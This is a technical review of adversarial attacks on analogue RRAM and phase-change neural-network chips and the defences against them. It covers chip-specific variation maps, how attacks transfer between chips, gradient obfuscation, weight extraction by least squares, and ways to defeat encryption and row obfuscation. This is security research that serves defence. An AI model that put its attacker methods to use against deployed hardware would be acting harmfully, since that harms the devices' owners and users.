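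The shifts in the converter levels come from 1,000 circuit simulations of a 40-nanometre process, and the tests covered two converter designs. A flash converter has a separate comparator for each of its 31 levels, so the shifts are independent and partly cancel. A successive-approximation (SAR) converter uses a single comparator for all levels, so they all shift in the same direction, which causes larger errors. The tests also covered two transistor sizes, since smaller transistors vary more.

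The shifts lowered the networks' accuracy, so Huang and colleagues fine-tuned the weights separately for each chip. In each of 250 steps, they ran a batch of 200 images through the chip, computed the corrections in software, and updated the weights. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 returned to 89–92%, close to the software baseline of about 92%. After fine-tuning, each chip had slightly different weights as well as its own converter errors.

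They then made adversarial examples from three sources and tried all of them on the same target chip:

| Source of the adversarial examples | Target's accuracy, VGG-8 | Target's accuracy, DenseNet-40 |
|---|---|---|
| None (clean images) | 89.4–91.5% | 91.0–91.8% |
| Original software network | 74.0–75.1% | 83.1–85.6% |
| Target's own weights, run in software without the converter errors | 51.2–83.4% | 84.7–89.5% |
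| Another chip, with the forward pass on that chip | 62.1–65.1% | 85.3–87.2% |

Each attack reduced accuracy to below 1% on the network it was made on, and to 0% on the source chip. On the target chip, the examples made on the source chip turned about 30% of the correct answers wrong for VGG-8 and 4 to 7% for DenseNet-40. The ranges cover the four combinations of converter and transistor size.

For VGG-8, having another chip gave the attacker an advantage of about ten points over having the original software. For DenseNet-40, it gave no advantage. Knowing the target's converter errors would have helped far more. An attacker who read out the target's weights but not its converter errors left at least half of the images correctly classified, whereas a hardware-in-the-loop attack on a chip, which includes those errors automatically, left none. This difference is the most direct evidence available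 that chip-specific variation matters to an attacker.

### Why the attack may have carried over badly

The choice of attack probably exaggerates the effect. Huang and colleagues used the C&W method, named after Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, which looks for the smallest change that causes an error. In its usual form it minimises

$$\|\delta\|_2^2 + c \cdot \max\left( Z_y(x+\delta) - \max_{i \ne y} Z_i(x+\delta), \; -\kappa \right)$$

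where $\delta$ is the change to the image, $Z_i$ is the network's score for class $i$, $y$ is the correct class and $c$ balances the two terms. The confidence setting $\kappa$ determines how far the wrong class must lead. At $\kappa = 0$, the usual default, the search has no reason to go on once the wrong class draws level, so the image ends up right next to the boundary between two classes.

A slightly different network can easily classify such an image correctly. Suppose the lead of the wrong class differs between two chips by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.3. If the lead is almost zero on the first chip, the image will revert to its correct class on the second about half the time, but with a lead of 1 it will almost never revert. For this reason, Carlini and Wagner proposed high-confidence examples for testing whether an attack carries over. Huang and colleagues do not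 state their value of $\kappa$ or how much the attack changed the images.

Their results for VGG-8 suggest that the examples did lie close to the boundary. This table shows the attack that used the target's weights without its converter errors, with the largest errors first:

| Converter and relative transistor width | Accuracy of the software copy before the attack | Target's accuracy under attack |
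|---|---|---|
| SAR, 9 | 74.75% | 83.43% |
| SAR, 10 | 83.89% | 78.78% |
| Flash, 9 | 89.31% | 65.73% |
| Flash, 10 | 90.54% | 51.22% |

In the last row, the copy has the same weights as the chip and is within a percentage point of its accuracy, yet half of the images that fool the copy do not fool the chip. A robust perturbation that fools one of two networks this similar should usually fool the other. A different effect may have helped the chip in the first row, where the copy misclassified a quarter of the images before any attack. If the attack only had to cause some error, it had already succeeded on those images and could leave them unchanged, so the chip would have received clean images.

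The figures for examples from another chip also fit this explanation. These examples overturned between 29 and 31% of correct answers in all four settings. If differences between the chips had stopped the attack, larger converter errors should have stopped it more often. Repeating the test with larger values of $\kappa$, or with PGD at a fixed limit, would show how much protection remains against an attacker who plans for the difference between chips.

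Changing the distance measure made less difference. When C&W measured distance by the number of changed pixels or by the largest change to any pixel, VGG-8 on the target chip kept 71.3% and 70.1% accuracy, respectively, against examples from the other chip. With the usual measure, it kept 63.4% in the same series. All three versions of C&W are designed to minimize the change, so this comparison doesn't settle the question.

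The individual fine-tuning also limits how far the result applies to RRAM in general. In the companion paper *Exploiting Process Variations to Protect Machine Learning Inference Engine from Chip Cloning*, Huang, Peng and colleagues (2021) copied weights tuned for one chip to others. Accuracy was 88–90% on the original chip and averaged 20–40% on the others. A manufacturer who used hardware-aware training could instead load the same weights onto every chip and expect them all to work. Such chips would behave more alike, and ordinary adversarial examples would probably carry over between them better than they did here.

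VADER's examples might carry over worse, since they depend on one chip's particular errors. In the earlier linear example, raising the third pixel by one unit changes the answer only because that chip's third cell reads too high. The attack fails on a chip whose third cell is accurate. Raising the first pixel by 0.6 units would work on both chips and needs no map. The published tests of VADER do not include a second chip, so this remains a prediction.

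Lammie and colleagues found that adversarial inputs made on a general model of their analogue chip also worked on the real chip, though less well than inputs made on the chip itself. Given this result, it seems too strong to say, as they too do, that inputs made on an analogue chip are specific to it and useless for attacking many devices at once.

### Which attackers could do this

Only an attacker with the target device in hand could plausibly make a full variation map. Sapui calls this person a laboratory adversary and assumes that they can open the package, probe the circuit and use oscilloscopes. Physical access is a reasonable assumption because many RRAM chips are meant for cameras, sensors and other devices that strangers can buy or steal. But a thief who keeps the device has little reason to fool it. The attack makes most sense if the device is supposed to constrain its owner, or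 if the attacker has it only briefly, for example during repair or shipping, and wants to fool it later. A supplier could also record the map before delivery. The main advantage of an adversarial image over rewriting the stored weights is that it leaves no trace in the chip.

An attacker who owns another device of the same model can learn the architecture and probably the intended weights. They can also measure what the two devices share, such as wiring losses, the shape of the cells' response to voltage, and the typical size of the errors. *On the Intrinsic Robustness of NVM Crossbars Against Adversarial Attacks* (Roy, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2020) studies a similar mismatch between the attacker's model of the crossbar and the target. Individual cells have different errors on every device, so an attacker who has only the other device can't use VADER or EFI as published. A better strategy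 would be to make examples that work on many simulated chips at once, with enough margin to survive the differences. Huang and colleagues' attack didn't do this, so their 30% for VGG-8 is more likely to be a lower bound than a typical result.

A remote attacker, who can only submit inputs and see the answers, cannot practically map the chip's errors. Least-squares estimation needs the inputs and outputs of each layer, and the final answer mixes the errors of all the layers. The attacker can still search for adversarial examples by trial and error. Because every answer comes from the real chip, the search accounts for its lasting errors without measuring them, although read noise makes some answers unreliable, so the attacker must repeat queries. If several customers share one chip, a remote attacker might also sense its power consumption from the inside. Sapui describes such attacks on reconfigurable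 digital chips in data centres, where a malicious program measures small voltage changes caused by its neighbour. Like someone with an oscilloscope, this attacker would recover the intended weights long before the deviations from them.

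## Evidence that the same variation protects the network

An attacker without a variation map has to craft images on another version of the network, usually the reference model, and the chip's errors then make those images less effective. Several groups have concluded that imperfect analogue hardware is itself a defence, one that needs nothing added because the errors are already there. Their best evidence comes from a physical chip, whereas the attack papers rely on simulation. It is harder to say how much protection remains once the attacker takes the hardware into account.

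### Smaller losses on simulated crossbars

In *Rethinking Non-idealities in Memristive Crossbars for Adversarial Robustness in Neural Networks*, Bhattacharjee and Panda (2020) say they are the first to make this case. They simulated crossbars of three sizes, with wire resistance and a 10% random spread in the cells' conductances. They loaded image classifiers onto these crossbars without hardware-aware training and attacked the resulting networks with FGSM and PGD. They crafted the adversarial images on the software network for some attacks and on the simulated crossbar for others.

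They measured robustness by the accuracy that the network loses to the attack, which is its accuracy on clean images minus its adversarial accuracy. For PGD on CIFAR-10, the losses in percentage points were:

| Network | Crafted in software, ε = 2/255 | Crafted on the crossbar, ε = 2/255 | Crafted in software, ε = 32/255 | Crafted on the crossbar, ε = 32/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 83.66 | – | 86.88 | – |
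| 16 by 16 crossbar | 74.79 | 71.78 | 78.41 | 73.92 |
| 32 by 32 crossbar | 73.48 | 71.13 | 77.54 | 73.36 |
| 64 by 64 crossbar | 70.28 | 67.92 | 72.40 | 71.06 |

Under attack, the crossbars lost 8 to 16 points less accuracy than the software. Against FGSM, their advantage on the same network was about 10 points. Bhattacharjee and Panda put the overall benefit at more than 10 to 20 points.

These gains are smaller drops from clean to adversarial accuracy, not increases in adversarial accuracy itself. Suppose an attack cuts a software network's accuracy from 90% to 3%, a loss of 87 points, and a chip's from 77% to 3%, a loss of 74 points. The chip counts as 13 points more robust, although both classify only 3% of attacked images correctly. Adversarial accuracy improves only if the loss shrinks by more than clean accuracy falls. Bhattacharjee and Panda found that clean accuracy fell further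 on larger crossbars, which also had the largest gains under PGD, so at least part of the benefit probably comes from lower clean accuracy.

Comparisons on the same crossbar don't have this problem. Images crafted on the 16 by 16 crossbar did 3.0 to 4.5 points less damage to it than images crafted in software. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, the difference was about 7 points. Bhattacharjee and Panda count this as extra robustness. But an attacker who can craft images on the crossbar can also craft them in software and submit whichever work better, so access to the crossbar can't weaken the attack. More likely, the search on the crossbar failed to find the most damaging images.

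Their explanation starts from the column current, which they write as $I_{\text{ideal}} - \gamma$, where $\gamma$ is the error. They treat the loss as proportional to the current, so an attack on the crossbar changes the image by

$$\Delta = \varepsilon \cdot \text{sign}\left(\nabla_x (I_{\text{ideal}} - \gamma)\right)$$

This differs from the change an attacker would compute in software, which explains why images crafted in software lose some of their effect. But the crossbar computes exactly $I_{\text{ideal}} - \gamma$, so the formula gives the right direction for attacking the crossbar and predicts that images crafted on it would do more damage.

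*Efficiency-driven Hardware Optimization for Adversarially Robust Neural Networks*, a 2021 follow-up by Bhattacharjee, Moitra and Panda, repeats the PGD losses for crossbar-crafted images, so it doesn't confirm them independently. In *On the Resiliency of an Analog Memristive Architecture against Adversarial Attacks*, Paudel, Pentsos and Tragoudas also found that an analogue memristor network was more resilient than its software version.

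### Attackers who don't know about the hardware

Roy and colleagues reported adversarial accuracy directly and varied what the attacker knew. They simulated three RRAM crossbars and rated each by its non-ideality factor, the average fraction by which the output current falls short of its ideal value. The factor was 0.07 for a 64 by 64 crossbar whose cells had a minimum resistance of 300 kilohms. With a minimum resistance of 100 kilohms, it was 0.14 for a 32 by 32 crossbar and 0.26 for a 64 by 64 one.

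The errors in these simulations come from resistance in the wires and circuits and from the way the cells respond to voltage. They are static, and every chip of the same design shares them. Roy and colleagues mention differences between chips only as a further obstacle to attackers. The attacker in their simulations therefore needs a good model of the design, while VADER's attacker needs a record of individual cells.

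They defined four attackers, who may or may not know the weights and may or may not take the analogue hardware into account. An attacker who knows the weights uses PGD with 30 steps. One who doesn't can train substitute networks to imitate the target's outputs, then craft images on those. The alternative is the Square Attack, a random search that keeps any change that raises the loss. Against attackers who assumed digital hardware, the CIFAR-10 network kept the following accuracy (in percent):

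| Attack | Digital hardware | Factor 0.07 | Factor 0.14 | Factor 0.26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.44 | 90.35 | 90.42 | 88.34 |
| Substitute networks, ε = 4/255 | 18.91 | 17.15 | 26.60 | 30.35 |
| Square Attack, ε = 4/255 | 9.29 | 36.47 | 73.79 | 71.18 |
| PGD, ε = 1/255 | 19.64 | 17.56 | 46.12 | 54.98 |
| PGD, ε = 2/255 | 0.51 | 0.45 | 8.51 | 17.22 |

The most non-ideal crossbar kept 54.98% accuracy under PGD at 1/255, over 35 points more than digital hardware, but lost 4 points on clean images. The gain over digital hardware was 22.69 points on CIFAR-100 and 9.90 on ImageNet. A lower starting accuracy can't explain these gains, though it could explain the figures from Bhattacharjee and Panda.

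The protection is large only against very small changes. A limit of 1/255 lets each pixel move by one brightness step in an 8-bit image. At two steps, the most non-ideal crossbar kept 17.22% accuracy, slightly less than digital hardware kept at one step. This could happen if the chip's gradient is equally strong at every pixel and the software's gradient has the right sign at three quarters of them. The changes at the quarter with the wrong sign would then cancel the effect of an equal number of correct changes. The attack would have half its intended effect, and doubling the limit $\varepsilon$ would restore it.

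The largest gain, 64.5 points, came against the Square Attack. Since this attack uses no gradients, Roy and colleagues concluded that the hardware must protect the network by changing its answers. But they ran the attack on digital hardware, and it stops searching as soon as the digital network makes a mistake. The images therefore end up just past the boundary between two classes, and may fail on the crossbar for the same reason that Huang and colleagues' attacks carried over poorly between chips.

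Roy and colleagues also tested a much simpler defence, rounding each pixel to 4 bits. It kept 75.85% accuracy under the Square Attack and 55.29% under PGD at 1/255, about the same as the better crossbars. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, had already defeated this kind of rounding on ImageNet with an attack designed around it. They also broke the other two defences Roy and colleagues used for comparison, which add randomness to the network or its input and, like rounding, had looked strong against attacks that did not account for them.

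### Attackers who use the hardware

In their second set of tests, Roy and colleagues let the attacker use a simulated crossbar to craft the images. Each row of the table uses one attacker crossbar, which matches only one of the targets (in bold). The digital column shows the same attack run entirely on digital hardware.

| Attack on CIFAR-10 | Digital hardware | Factor 0.07 | Factor 0.14 | Factor 0.26 |
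|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substitute networks, ε = 4/255 | 18.91 | 1.95 | 1.45 | **1.27** |
| Square Attack, ε = 8/255, 30 queries | 67.50 | 71.80 | **66.60** | 64.10 |
| PGD, ε = 1/255 | 19.64 | 43.45 | 31.78 | **28.84** |
| PGD, ε = 2/255 | 0.51 | 6.98 | 2.13 | **1.87** |

With a matching crossbar, the PGD attacker reduced accuracy from 54.98% to 28.84%. About a quarter of the original gain remained, and at 2/255 the crossbar's advantage over digital hardware was 1.36 points. The Square Attack worked slightly better on the matching crossbar than on digital hardware, but the difference is within sampling error for 1,000 images. The attack was limited to 30 queries because the simulation was slow, so the result is weak evidence of what an attacker with more queries could do.

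The remaining advantage under PGD may also come from an imperfect attack. The attacker ran each image forward through the simulated crossbar but computed the gradient as if the hardware were ideal. Athalye and colleagues recommend this kind of approximation for systems without usable derivatives, but note that it often needs more steps because each gradient is slightly wrong. Roy and colleagues used 30 steps on both kinds of hardware. Their crossbar model is itself a small neural network, so an attacker in the simulation could have computed most of its derivatives exactly.

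Attacks that used substitute networks gave the opposite result. Images crafted from the crossbar's outputs left 1.27% accuracy, compared with 18.91% for the same procedure on digital hardware. The crossbar may have made the network much easier to attack, or the substitutes trained on its outputs may simply have been better. The second explanation is plausible because the same images left only 1.95% on the nearly ideal crossbar, which otherwise behaved much like digital hardware. Testing those images on the digital network would have settled the question. On CIFAR-100, the attack does seem to have depended on the hardware, since the nearly ideal crossbar kept 8.54%, close to the digital figure of 9.88%, while the most non-ideal one kept 2.17%.

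An attacker with a wrong model of the crossbar can do worse than one with no model. The nearly ideal crossbar kept 43.45% accuracy against a PGD attacker who used the most non-ideal crossbar, but only 17.56% against one who assumed digital hardware. The paper's text gives the second figure as 0.60%, which is the ImageNet result. With the correct figure the gap is smaller, but the wrong model is still worse than none against this target. The opposite is true for the crossbar with a factor of 0.14, which kept 31.78% against the attacker with the wrong model and 46.12% against the attacker with no model. An attacker therefore does best with the model closest to the target, which for a nearly ideal chip may be the plain software network.

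### Attacks on a physical phase-change chip

Lammie and colleagues (*Nature Communications*, February 2025) tested the idea on a physical chip, IBM's HERMES. The chip has 64 cores, each with a 256 by 256 crossbar, and stores every weight in four phase-change devices, two for the positive part and two for the negative. Phase-change memory sets its conductance by switching a material between crystalline and glassy states. Like RRAM, it has programming errors, read noise and drift, but their sizes and causes differ, so the results don't transfer directly to RRAM.

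The team attacked a small CIFAR-10 classifier in five versions: the original software network, the same network after hardware-aware training, a simulated digital accelerator with 4-bit weights, a simulation of the analogue chip, and the chip itself. Accuracy on clean images fell from 88.42% for the original to 84.31% on the chip. They used PGD, the Square Attack, and OnePixel, which searches for a damaging change to a very small part of the image. They varied the strength of each attack and inspected the images to exclude changes large enough to alter the correct label.

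The chip was the most robust version against all three attacks, and its simulation gave similar results. The digital accelerator came next, followed by the network with hardware-aware training and then the original. Lammie and colleagues counted only images that the network had classified correctly before the attack, so a fall in clean accuracy does not in itself register as robustness. It could still lower the attack's success rate slightly if the chip mainly misclassified the images that were easiest to attack. For an attack that fools 85% of correctly classified images, a 4.1-point loss of accuracy made up entirely of images it would have fooled would lower the success rate to about 84.3%, which is too small a change to explain a large difference.

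In these tests, the attacker crafted the images for the chip on the simulation, which matched the chip's typical errors but not its individual ones, while attackers of the other versions could use their actual targets. A second test removed this disadvantage by running a hardware-in-the-loop PGD attack on the chip itself. The resulting images did more damage to the chip than those from the simulation, but less than attacks on the digital accelerator did to that accelerator. The same was true of OnePixel, an attack that needs only the network's outputs.

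This is the strongest evidence that variation protects a network even from an attacker who has the chip. Its main weakness is the treatment of read noise. The attacker's least-squares estimate of the weights averages out much of the noise, but the intermediate values in each attack step come from a single noisy run. The usual way to attack a noisy network is to repeat each step and average the gradients, but Lammie and colleagues don't describe doing this. OnePixel and the Square Attack don't use gradients, but noise can still affect them, because the search may keep a change that only looked better due to noise.

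### Which errors gave the protection

To find the source of the robustness, Lammie and colleagues simulated four kinds of noise, one at a time. They added noise to either the weights or the crossbar's outputs, and either fixed it once, like static variation, or redrew it during operation, like read noise. They scaled each kind until it lowered clean accuracy by 5 points, then repeated the PGD evaluation ten times.

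Noise on the outputs protected the network more than noise in the weights. Fixed and fresh noise gave about the same protection. Lammie and colleagues concluded that protection depended mostly on the noise's magnitude and on whether its effect depends on the input, and that the noise's location and recurrence mattered little. But the experiment can't separate input dependence from location, because the effect depended on the input for all of the weight noise and none of the output noise.

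The finding about recurrence matters for VADER because a variation map records fixed errors in the weights. A chip that has only fixed errors is a network with slightly different weights, and an attacker who knows those errors exactly can use PGD to follow its true gradient. There is no obvious reason why random errors should make such a network much harder to attack. The result would make sense if the simulation drew new fixed errors between crafting the images and testing them, because the attacker would then have prepared for a different chip. Lammie and colleagues don't specify whether the ten repetitions kept the errors that the attacker had seen. Until someone tests this, the result doesn't show that fixed errors protect a chip from an attacker with an accurate map.

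More noise gave more protection but lowered ordinary accuracy. Weight noise alone matched the chip's robustness only when it was strong enough to lower accuracy by about 5 points. Noise that lowered accuracy by 1 or 2.5 points helped much less. In a simulation of drift, accuracy fell from 87.1% to 80.9% over a week while robustness tended to rise. Lammie and colleagues expect the protection to shrink as engineers make devices more precise, and suggest that designers could deliberately add noise to the outputs.

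In simulations of larger networks, the different versions also ranked in a similar order of robustness. These networks were an image classifier for 10,000 species of plants and animals and RoBERTa, a language model with about 125 million parameters, which was given the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. RoBERTa's accuracy was 86.20% in software and 81.96% on the simulated chip. The attack on RoBERTa replaced words in ways meant to preserve the meaning, and it succeeded less often on the simulated chip.

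The language result is harder to interpret because the altered sentences often don't keep their meaning. One question about visiting historic sights became a string that begins "Dodo want go see see sights". The network's original answer may no longer be right for such a sentence, so a changed answer isn't clearly a mistake.

### Obscured gradients and averaging over noise

A network can seem robust because its gradients are misleading, even though small changes to the image can still fool it. Athalye and colleagues call this gradient obfuscation, and found that seven of the nine published defences they examined relied on it. With attacks designed for each defence, they defeated six of the seven completely and the other partially.

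Rounding can obscure gradients because its output moves in jumps, which leaves no useful slope. The remedy is to run the real system forward and use a smooth approximation for the gradient, much as Roy and colleagues and Lammie and colleagues did. Randomness obscures gradients in another way. Each run gives a different gradient, so an attack that trusts a single run keeps changing direction. The standard test of a random defence is to average over many runs:

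$$\nabla_x \, \mathbb{E}_z\left[J(x, z)\right] \approx \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \nabla_x J(x, z_t)$$

Here $z_t$ is the noise in run $t$, and $T$ is the number of runs per attack step. Suppose a pixel's true gradient is 0.2 and the noise in each run has a standard deviation of 1. A single run gives the correct sign about 58% of the time, the average of 25 runs about 84%, and the average of 100 runs about 98%.

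Averaging can reverse the verdict on a defence, as Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) showed in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*. They took a method that adds random noise to the weights at every run and combined it with adversarial training on 100 classes of ImageNet. Adversarial accuracy under PGD with ten steps was:

| Limit ε | Without noise | With noise, ordinary PGD | With noise, gradients averaged over 25 runs |
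|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 65.44% | 70.26% | 62.70% |
| 4/255 | 50.94% | 60.60% | 44.50% |

The noise seemed to add 5 to 10 points under ordinary PGD, but the noisy network did worse than the one without noise under the averaged attack. Noise in the intermediate values gave the same pattern. RRAM read noise may not behave the same way, since the network had learned how much noise to add and real read noise may be much smaller. But the result shows that a gain of the size reported for analogue hardware can disappear under the right attack.

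Athalye and colleagues list several warning signs of obscured gradients. Two of them are that an attacker without gradients may do better than one with them, and that a larger limit on changes to the input may not make the attack more successful. The results of Bhattacharjee and Panda resemble both signs. Images crafted in software did more damage than those crafted on the crossbar, and on the 64 by 64 crossbar, doubling the limit from 2/255 to 4/255 slightly reduced the damage from crossbar-crafted images, from 67.92 to 67.14 points. Bhattacharjee and Panda attribute the protection to gradient obfuscation, which they regard as a benefit. The absence of warning signs would not prove that protection is real, since the defence that Popovic and colleagues tested had passed the whole checklist.

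None of the crossbar studies described here reports averaging gradients over noise. Averaging would have made no difference for Roy and colleagues, whose simulated errors don't change between runs, but it could matter a great deal for Lammie and colleagues. *On the Noise Stability and Robustness of Adversarially Trained Networks* (2021) compares crossbar errors with added Gaussian noise, but computes the attacks on a noise-free network, so it tests an attacker who ignores both. Sorrentino, Covi and colleagues averaged over hardware noise in 2026, but to reconstruct training data rather than to cause misclassification.

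Averaging over runs does not remove static variation, because the error is the same each time. To test whether static variation protects the network, an attacker needs the gradient of the deployed model with its fixed errors included.

### How both findings can be true

The papers on attacks and the papers on protection mostly make different comparisons. Lv and colleagues and Shang and colleagues compared attacks on the same simulated chip and found that an attack works better when it is informed by the chip's errors. The papers on protection compared the same kind of attack on different hardware and found that it does less damage on an imperfect chip.

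In the PGD results of Roy and colleagues at 1/255, knowing the most non-ideal crossbar's errors helped the attacker, but the crossbar was still harder to attack than digital hardware. The crossbar kept 28.84% accuracy against the informed attacker and 54.98% against the uninformed one, while digital hardware kept 19.64%.

| Study | What the attacker knew about the chip | Kind of variation | Compared with | Result |
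|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bhattacharjee and Panda | Nothing, or the full simulated crossbar | Wire resistance and conductance spread | Software network | 8–16 points less accuracy lost under PGD |
| Roy and colleagues, uninformed PGD | Nothing | Static, shared by all chips of a design | Digital hardware | From 2 points worse to 35 better at 1/255 |
| Roy and colleagues, matched PGD | The correct crossbar model | Static, shared by all chips of a design | Digital hardware | 9 points better at 1/255, 1 at 2/255 |
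| Lammie and colleagues | Typical errors, or access to the chip | Static variation and read noise | Digital accelerator | Fewer successful attacks |
| Lv and colleagues | Every error | Static | PGD and PGD\* on the same chip | Nearly 100% success |
| Shang and colleagues | Every error, in most tests | Static | PGD on the same chip | 33–62% of images misclassified |

Li and colleagues go beyond comparing attacks and call variation a security threat in itself. That would be true only if the best attack on the chip did more damage than the best attack on the same network without errors. Lv and colleagues found their simulated CIFAR-10 chip less robust than its reference model, but the two networks had probably been trained differently. VADER's own results can't show whether the claim is true, because its gradient difference is zero on a chip without errors.

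The claim that device variation protects the network is well supported for attackers who prepare their images on the reference model and keep the changes small. Joksas and colleagues studied this kind of attacker and found that training with simulated device errors improves robustness. The evidence is weaker for attackers who know the hardware. It consists mainly of the 9-point advantage that Roy and colleagues found at 1/255 and the hardware-in-the-loop tests by Lammie and colleagues. Both studies used approximate gradients, and a better attack might remove some or all of the advantage.

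The attacks also change the input in different ways. Roy and colleagues allowed a tiny change to every pixel of an ordinary network's input, while VADER changes ten pixels by almost any amount and targets networks with adversarial training. A chip's errors could hinder the first attack and help the second, so a gain against PGD is weak evidence of protection against VADER. It is also weak evidence of protection against attacks on the stored weights or the circuits. Sapui makes the more general point that tolerance of random noise doesn't make new kinds of AI hardware resistant to deliberate physical attacks.

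### The missing test on an RRAM chip

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a test of adversarial images on a physical RRAM chip. The closest work is *Improving the accuracy and robustness of RRAM-based in-memory computing* (Cherupally, Meng and colleagues, 2022), which simulates networks using noise measured on prototype chips. These chips store weights of +1 or −1 in pairs of cells and add up 64 products at a time. The researchers used 128,000 measurements to work out how often each true sum produced each possible output of the chip's converter. For every sum, their simulated networks then drew a random output according to these frequencies.

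With this noise in both training and operation, adversarial accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose by up to about 6 points over conventional training. The hardware's rounding obscures gradients, so Cherupally and colleagues crafted their attacks on a substitute network, which avoids one source of false robustness. However, their comparison changes the training and the hardware noise together, so it can't show how much the noise in operation contributed.

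The simulation also turns lasting errors into random ones. If one column on the real chip always reads too high, the simulation includes that error in the frequencies for all columns and gives each simulated sum a fresh random error. An attacker could learn and exploit the real column's error, but the simulated errors have no fixed pattern to learn. Although the study used real measurements, it therefore leaves out the information that VADER's attacker would use.

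Some RRAM chips are already large enough for a direct test. NeuRRAM, for example, has run a CIFAR-10 classifier, and the least-squares method that Lammie and colleagues used on phase-change memory would also work on RRAM. An informative test would run the same trained weights on the chip and on digital hardware, with the attacker crafting images on each and averaging the gradients over repeated runs. Testing the first chip's images on a second chip with the same weights would show how much of any protection depends on the attacker not having the target chip.

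## Defences and how well they have been tested

A defence against VADER or EFI can hide the chip's deviations, repair them, train the network to withstand them, or detect the attack. Most available defences come from work on other problems, such as preventing the theft of a network or keeping it accurate on faulty hardware. Lv and colleagues appear to be the only researchers who report stopping an attacker who has a variation map, and they give no figures.

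### Blocking access to the cells

Shang and colleagues consider destroying the chip's read port once the network is in place, so that an attacker can't read the cells and has no direct way to map them. Engineers have protected secrets in memory this way. Shang and colleagues object that the owner could then no longer update the network, and they think the method suits only networks that never change and are stored in stable digital memory.

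The objection is sound, and owners would lose more than updates, because the controller also needs the port to correct drift. But Joksas and colleagues point out that programming the cells often requires specialised hardware and may not be feasible after deployment, so fixing a vulnerability might mean recalling the devices anyway. Owners in that position have little to lose. For others, a lock that opens only for authenticated updates would keep the port usable, although anyone who broke the lock could make a map.

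An attacker could still estimate the weights after the port was destroyed, because a crossbar effectively reads its cells whenever it multiplies. Anyone who can record a layer's inputs and outputs can estimate its weights by least squares, as Lammie and colleagues did. The chip would therefore have to shield its intermediate values as well.

*Review of Security Techniques for Memristor Computing Systems* (Zou, Du and Kvatinsky, 2022) describes a different defence, designed by Yang and colleagues, that raises the read voltage so that every query shifts the conductances slightly. After a limited number of queries, accuracy drops sharply unless an authorised user restores the weights. According to *Survey of Security Issues in Memristor-based Machine Learning Accelerators for RF Analysis* (2023), this frequent reprogramming uses energy and causes delay and downtime.

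The design targets attackers who copy a network by collecting many of its outputs, and it would do little against one who maps the individual cells. Reading a crossbar row by row exposes each cell to the voltage only once, about the same as classifying one image in a fully connected layer. The 2,000 random inputs that Lammie and colleagues used would do far more damage, so the design might force an attacker to read row by row, which requires control of the row voltages.

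### Hiding the weights behind a key

Most published protection for RRAM networks assumes that a thief can read the cells, and tries to make the readings useless. Zou, Du and Kvatinsky compare the main methods, whose costs differ considerably:

| Method | Extra writes for each inference | True weights exposed during computation | Other costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypting all weights | All weights | Yes | Delay and energy |
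| Encrypting the most important weights | A few per layer | Yes, one layer at a time | Delay and energy, but less |
| Obscuring row or column connections | None | No | Switching circuits |
| Storing some columns as complements | None | No | Extra circuits |
| Combining each weight with a key bit | None | No | Twice as many cells, single-bit cells only |
| Tuning the weights to one chip's errors | None | No | Separate training for each chip |

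Encryption has a weakness specific to this hardware, because the chip must decrypt the weights before using them and the cells keep their state without power. Zou, Du and Kvatinsky describe an attacker who monitors power consumption to tell when the decrypted weights are in the cells, then switches the chip off and reads them.

Rewriting the cells for every inference would hinder VADER as a side effect, because each write produces new programming errors and the attacker's map would be largely out of date by the next image. But a chip that classified one image per second would rewrite its cells 86,400 times a day, and cells that could survive a million writes would wear out in less than 12 days. Encrypting only the most important weights, about 20 per layer in one large network, avoids most of the wear but leaves most of the errors as the attacker measured them.

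The other methods leave the stored weights unchanged and hide how to interpret them. *Security Enhancement for RRAM Computing System through Obfuscating Crossbar Row Connections* (Zou, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) keeps the positive and negative cells in separate crossbars and obscures which row of one belongs with which row of the other. A thief who pairs the rows incorrectly subtracts the wrong cells from each other. Trying every arrangement would take more than $(16!)^{17}$ attempts, a number with 227 digits. Networks extracted with the wrong pairings classified fewer than 20% of images correctly. The design needs no extra writes and little additional area.

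*Efficient and Encrypted Inference using Binarized Neural Networks within In-Memory Computing Architectures* (2025) applies a key to networks whose weights are all +1 or −1. The key defines a matrix $D$ that flips the signs of some rows and a matrix $P$ that changes their order. The crossbar stores $W^* = PDW$, and the chip transforms each input in the same way, to $X^* = PDX$. The result stays the same because the two transformations cancel:

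$$(W^*)^T X^* = W^T D P^T P D X = W^T X$$

For example, the weights (1, −1, 1) and inputs (1, 1, −1) give a sum of −1. If the key flips the second row, the crossbar stores (1, 1, 1) and receives (1, −1, −1), which also gives −1.

*Enhancing Security of Memristor Computing System Through Secure Weight Mapping* (2022) proposes storing selected columns of weights as their complements, so that a high conductance may represent a low weight. An attacker trying to steal the weights does not know which columns are complemented.

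None of this would stop VADER's attacker for long, because that attacker already has the trained weights and doesn't have to guess among the enormous number of possible arrangements. The attacker can compare each measured row with the intended rows in the reference model. If the intended conductances in a layer vary with a standard deviation of 20% of the range, and each cell has an error of 5%, a measured row would differ from its own intended values by about 5% per cell and from those of another row by about 29%. With 64 cells in a row, the attacker would almost never confuse the two, and could put 16 rows in order with at most 256 comparisons. Working out which columns are complements would be easier still, since each has only two possibilities.

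A manufacturer who also keeps the software weights secret gets more protection, because an attacker needs the intended values to compute a map, which is the difference between them and the measured values. But least-squares estimation recovers the weights as the layer applies them, so an attacker who records the layer's final outputs, and its inputs before the keyed circuits transform them, doesn't need the key.

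Some designs derive the key from device variation using a physical unclonable function (PUF), a circuit whose random physical differences make each chip respond differently to the same challenge. In *Integrated Architecture for Neural Networks and Security Primitives using RRAM Crossbar* (2023), the chip applies a pulse that has a 50% chance of switching each cell, then uses the crossbar's responses as the key. A server encrypts the weights for that one chip and sends them with the challenge. The chip decrypts them and writes them over the random pattern in the same crossbar. This protects the weights in transit but leaves them readable once they are decrypted. It also complicates updates, since the server has to prepare a different file for every chip.

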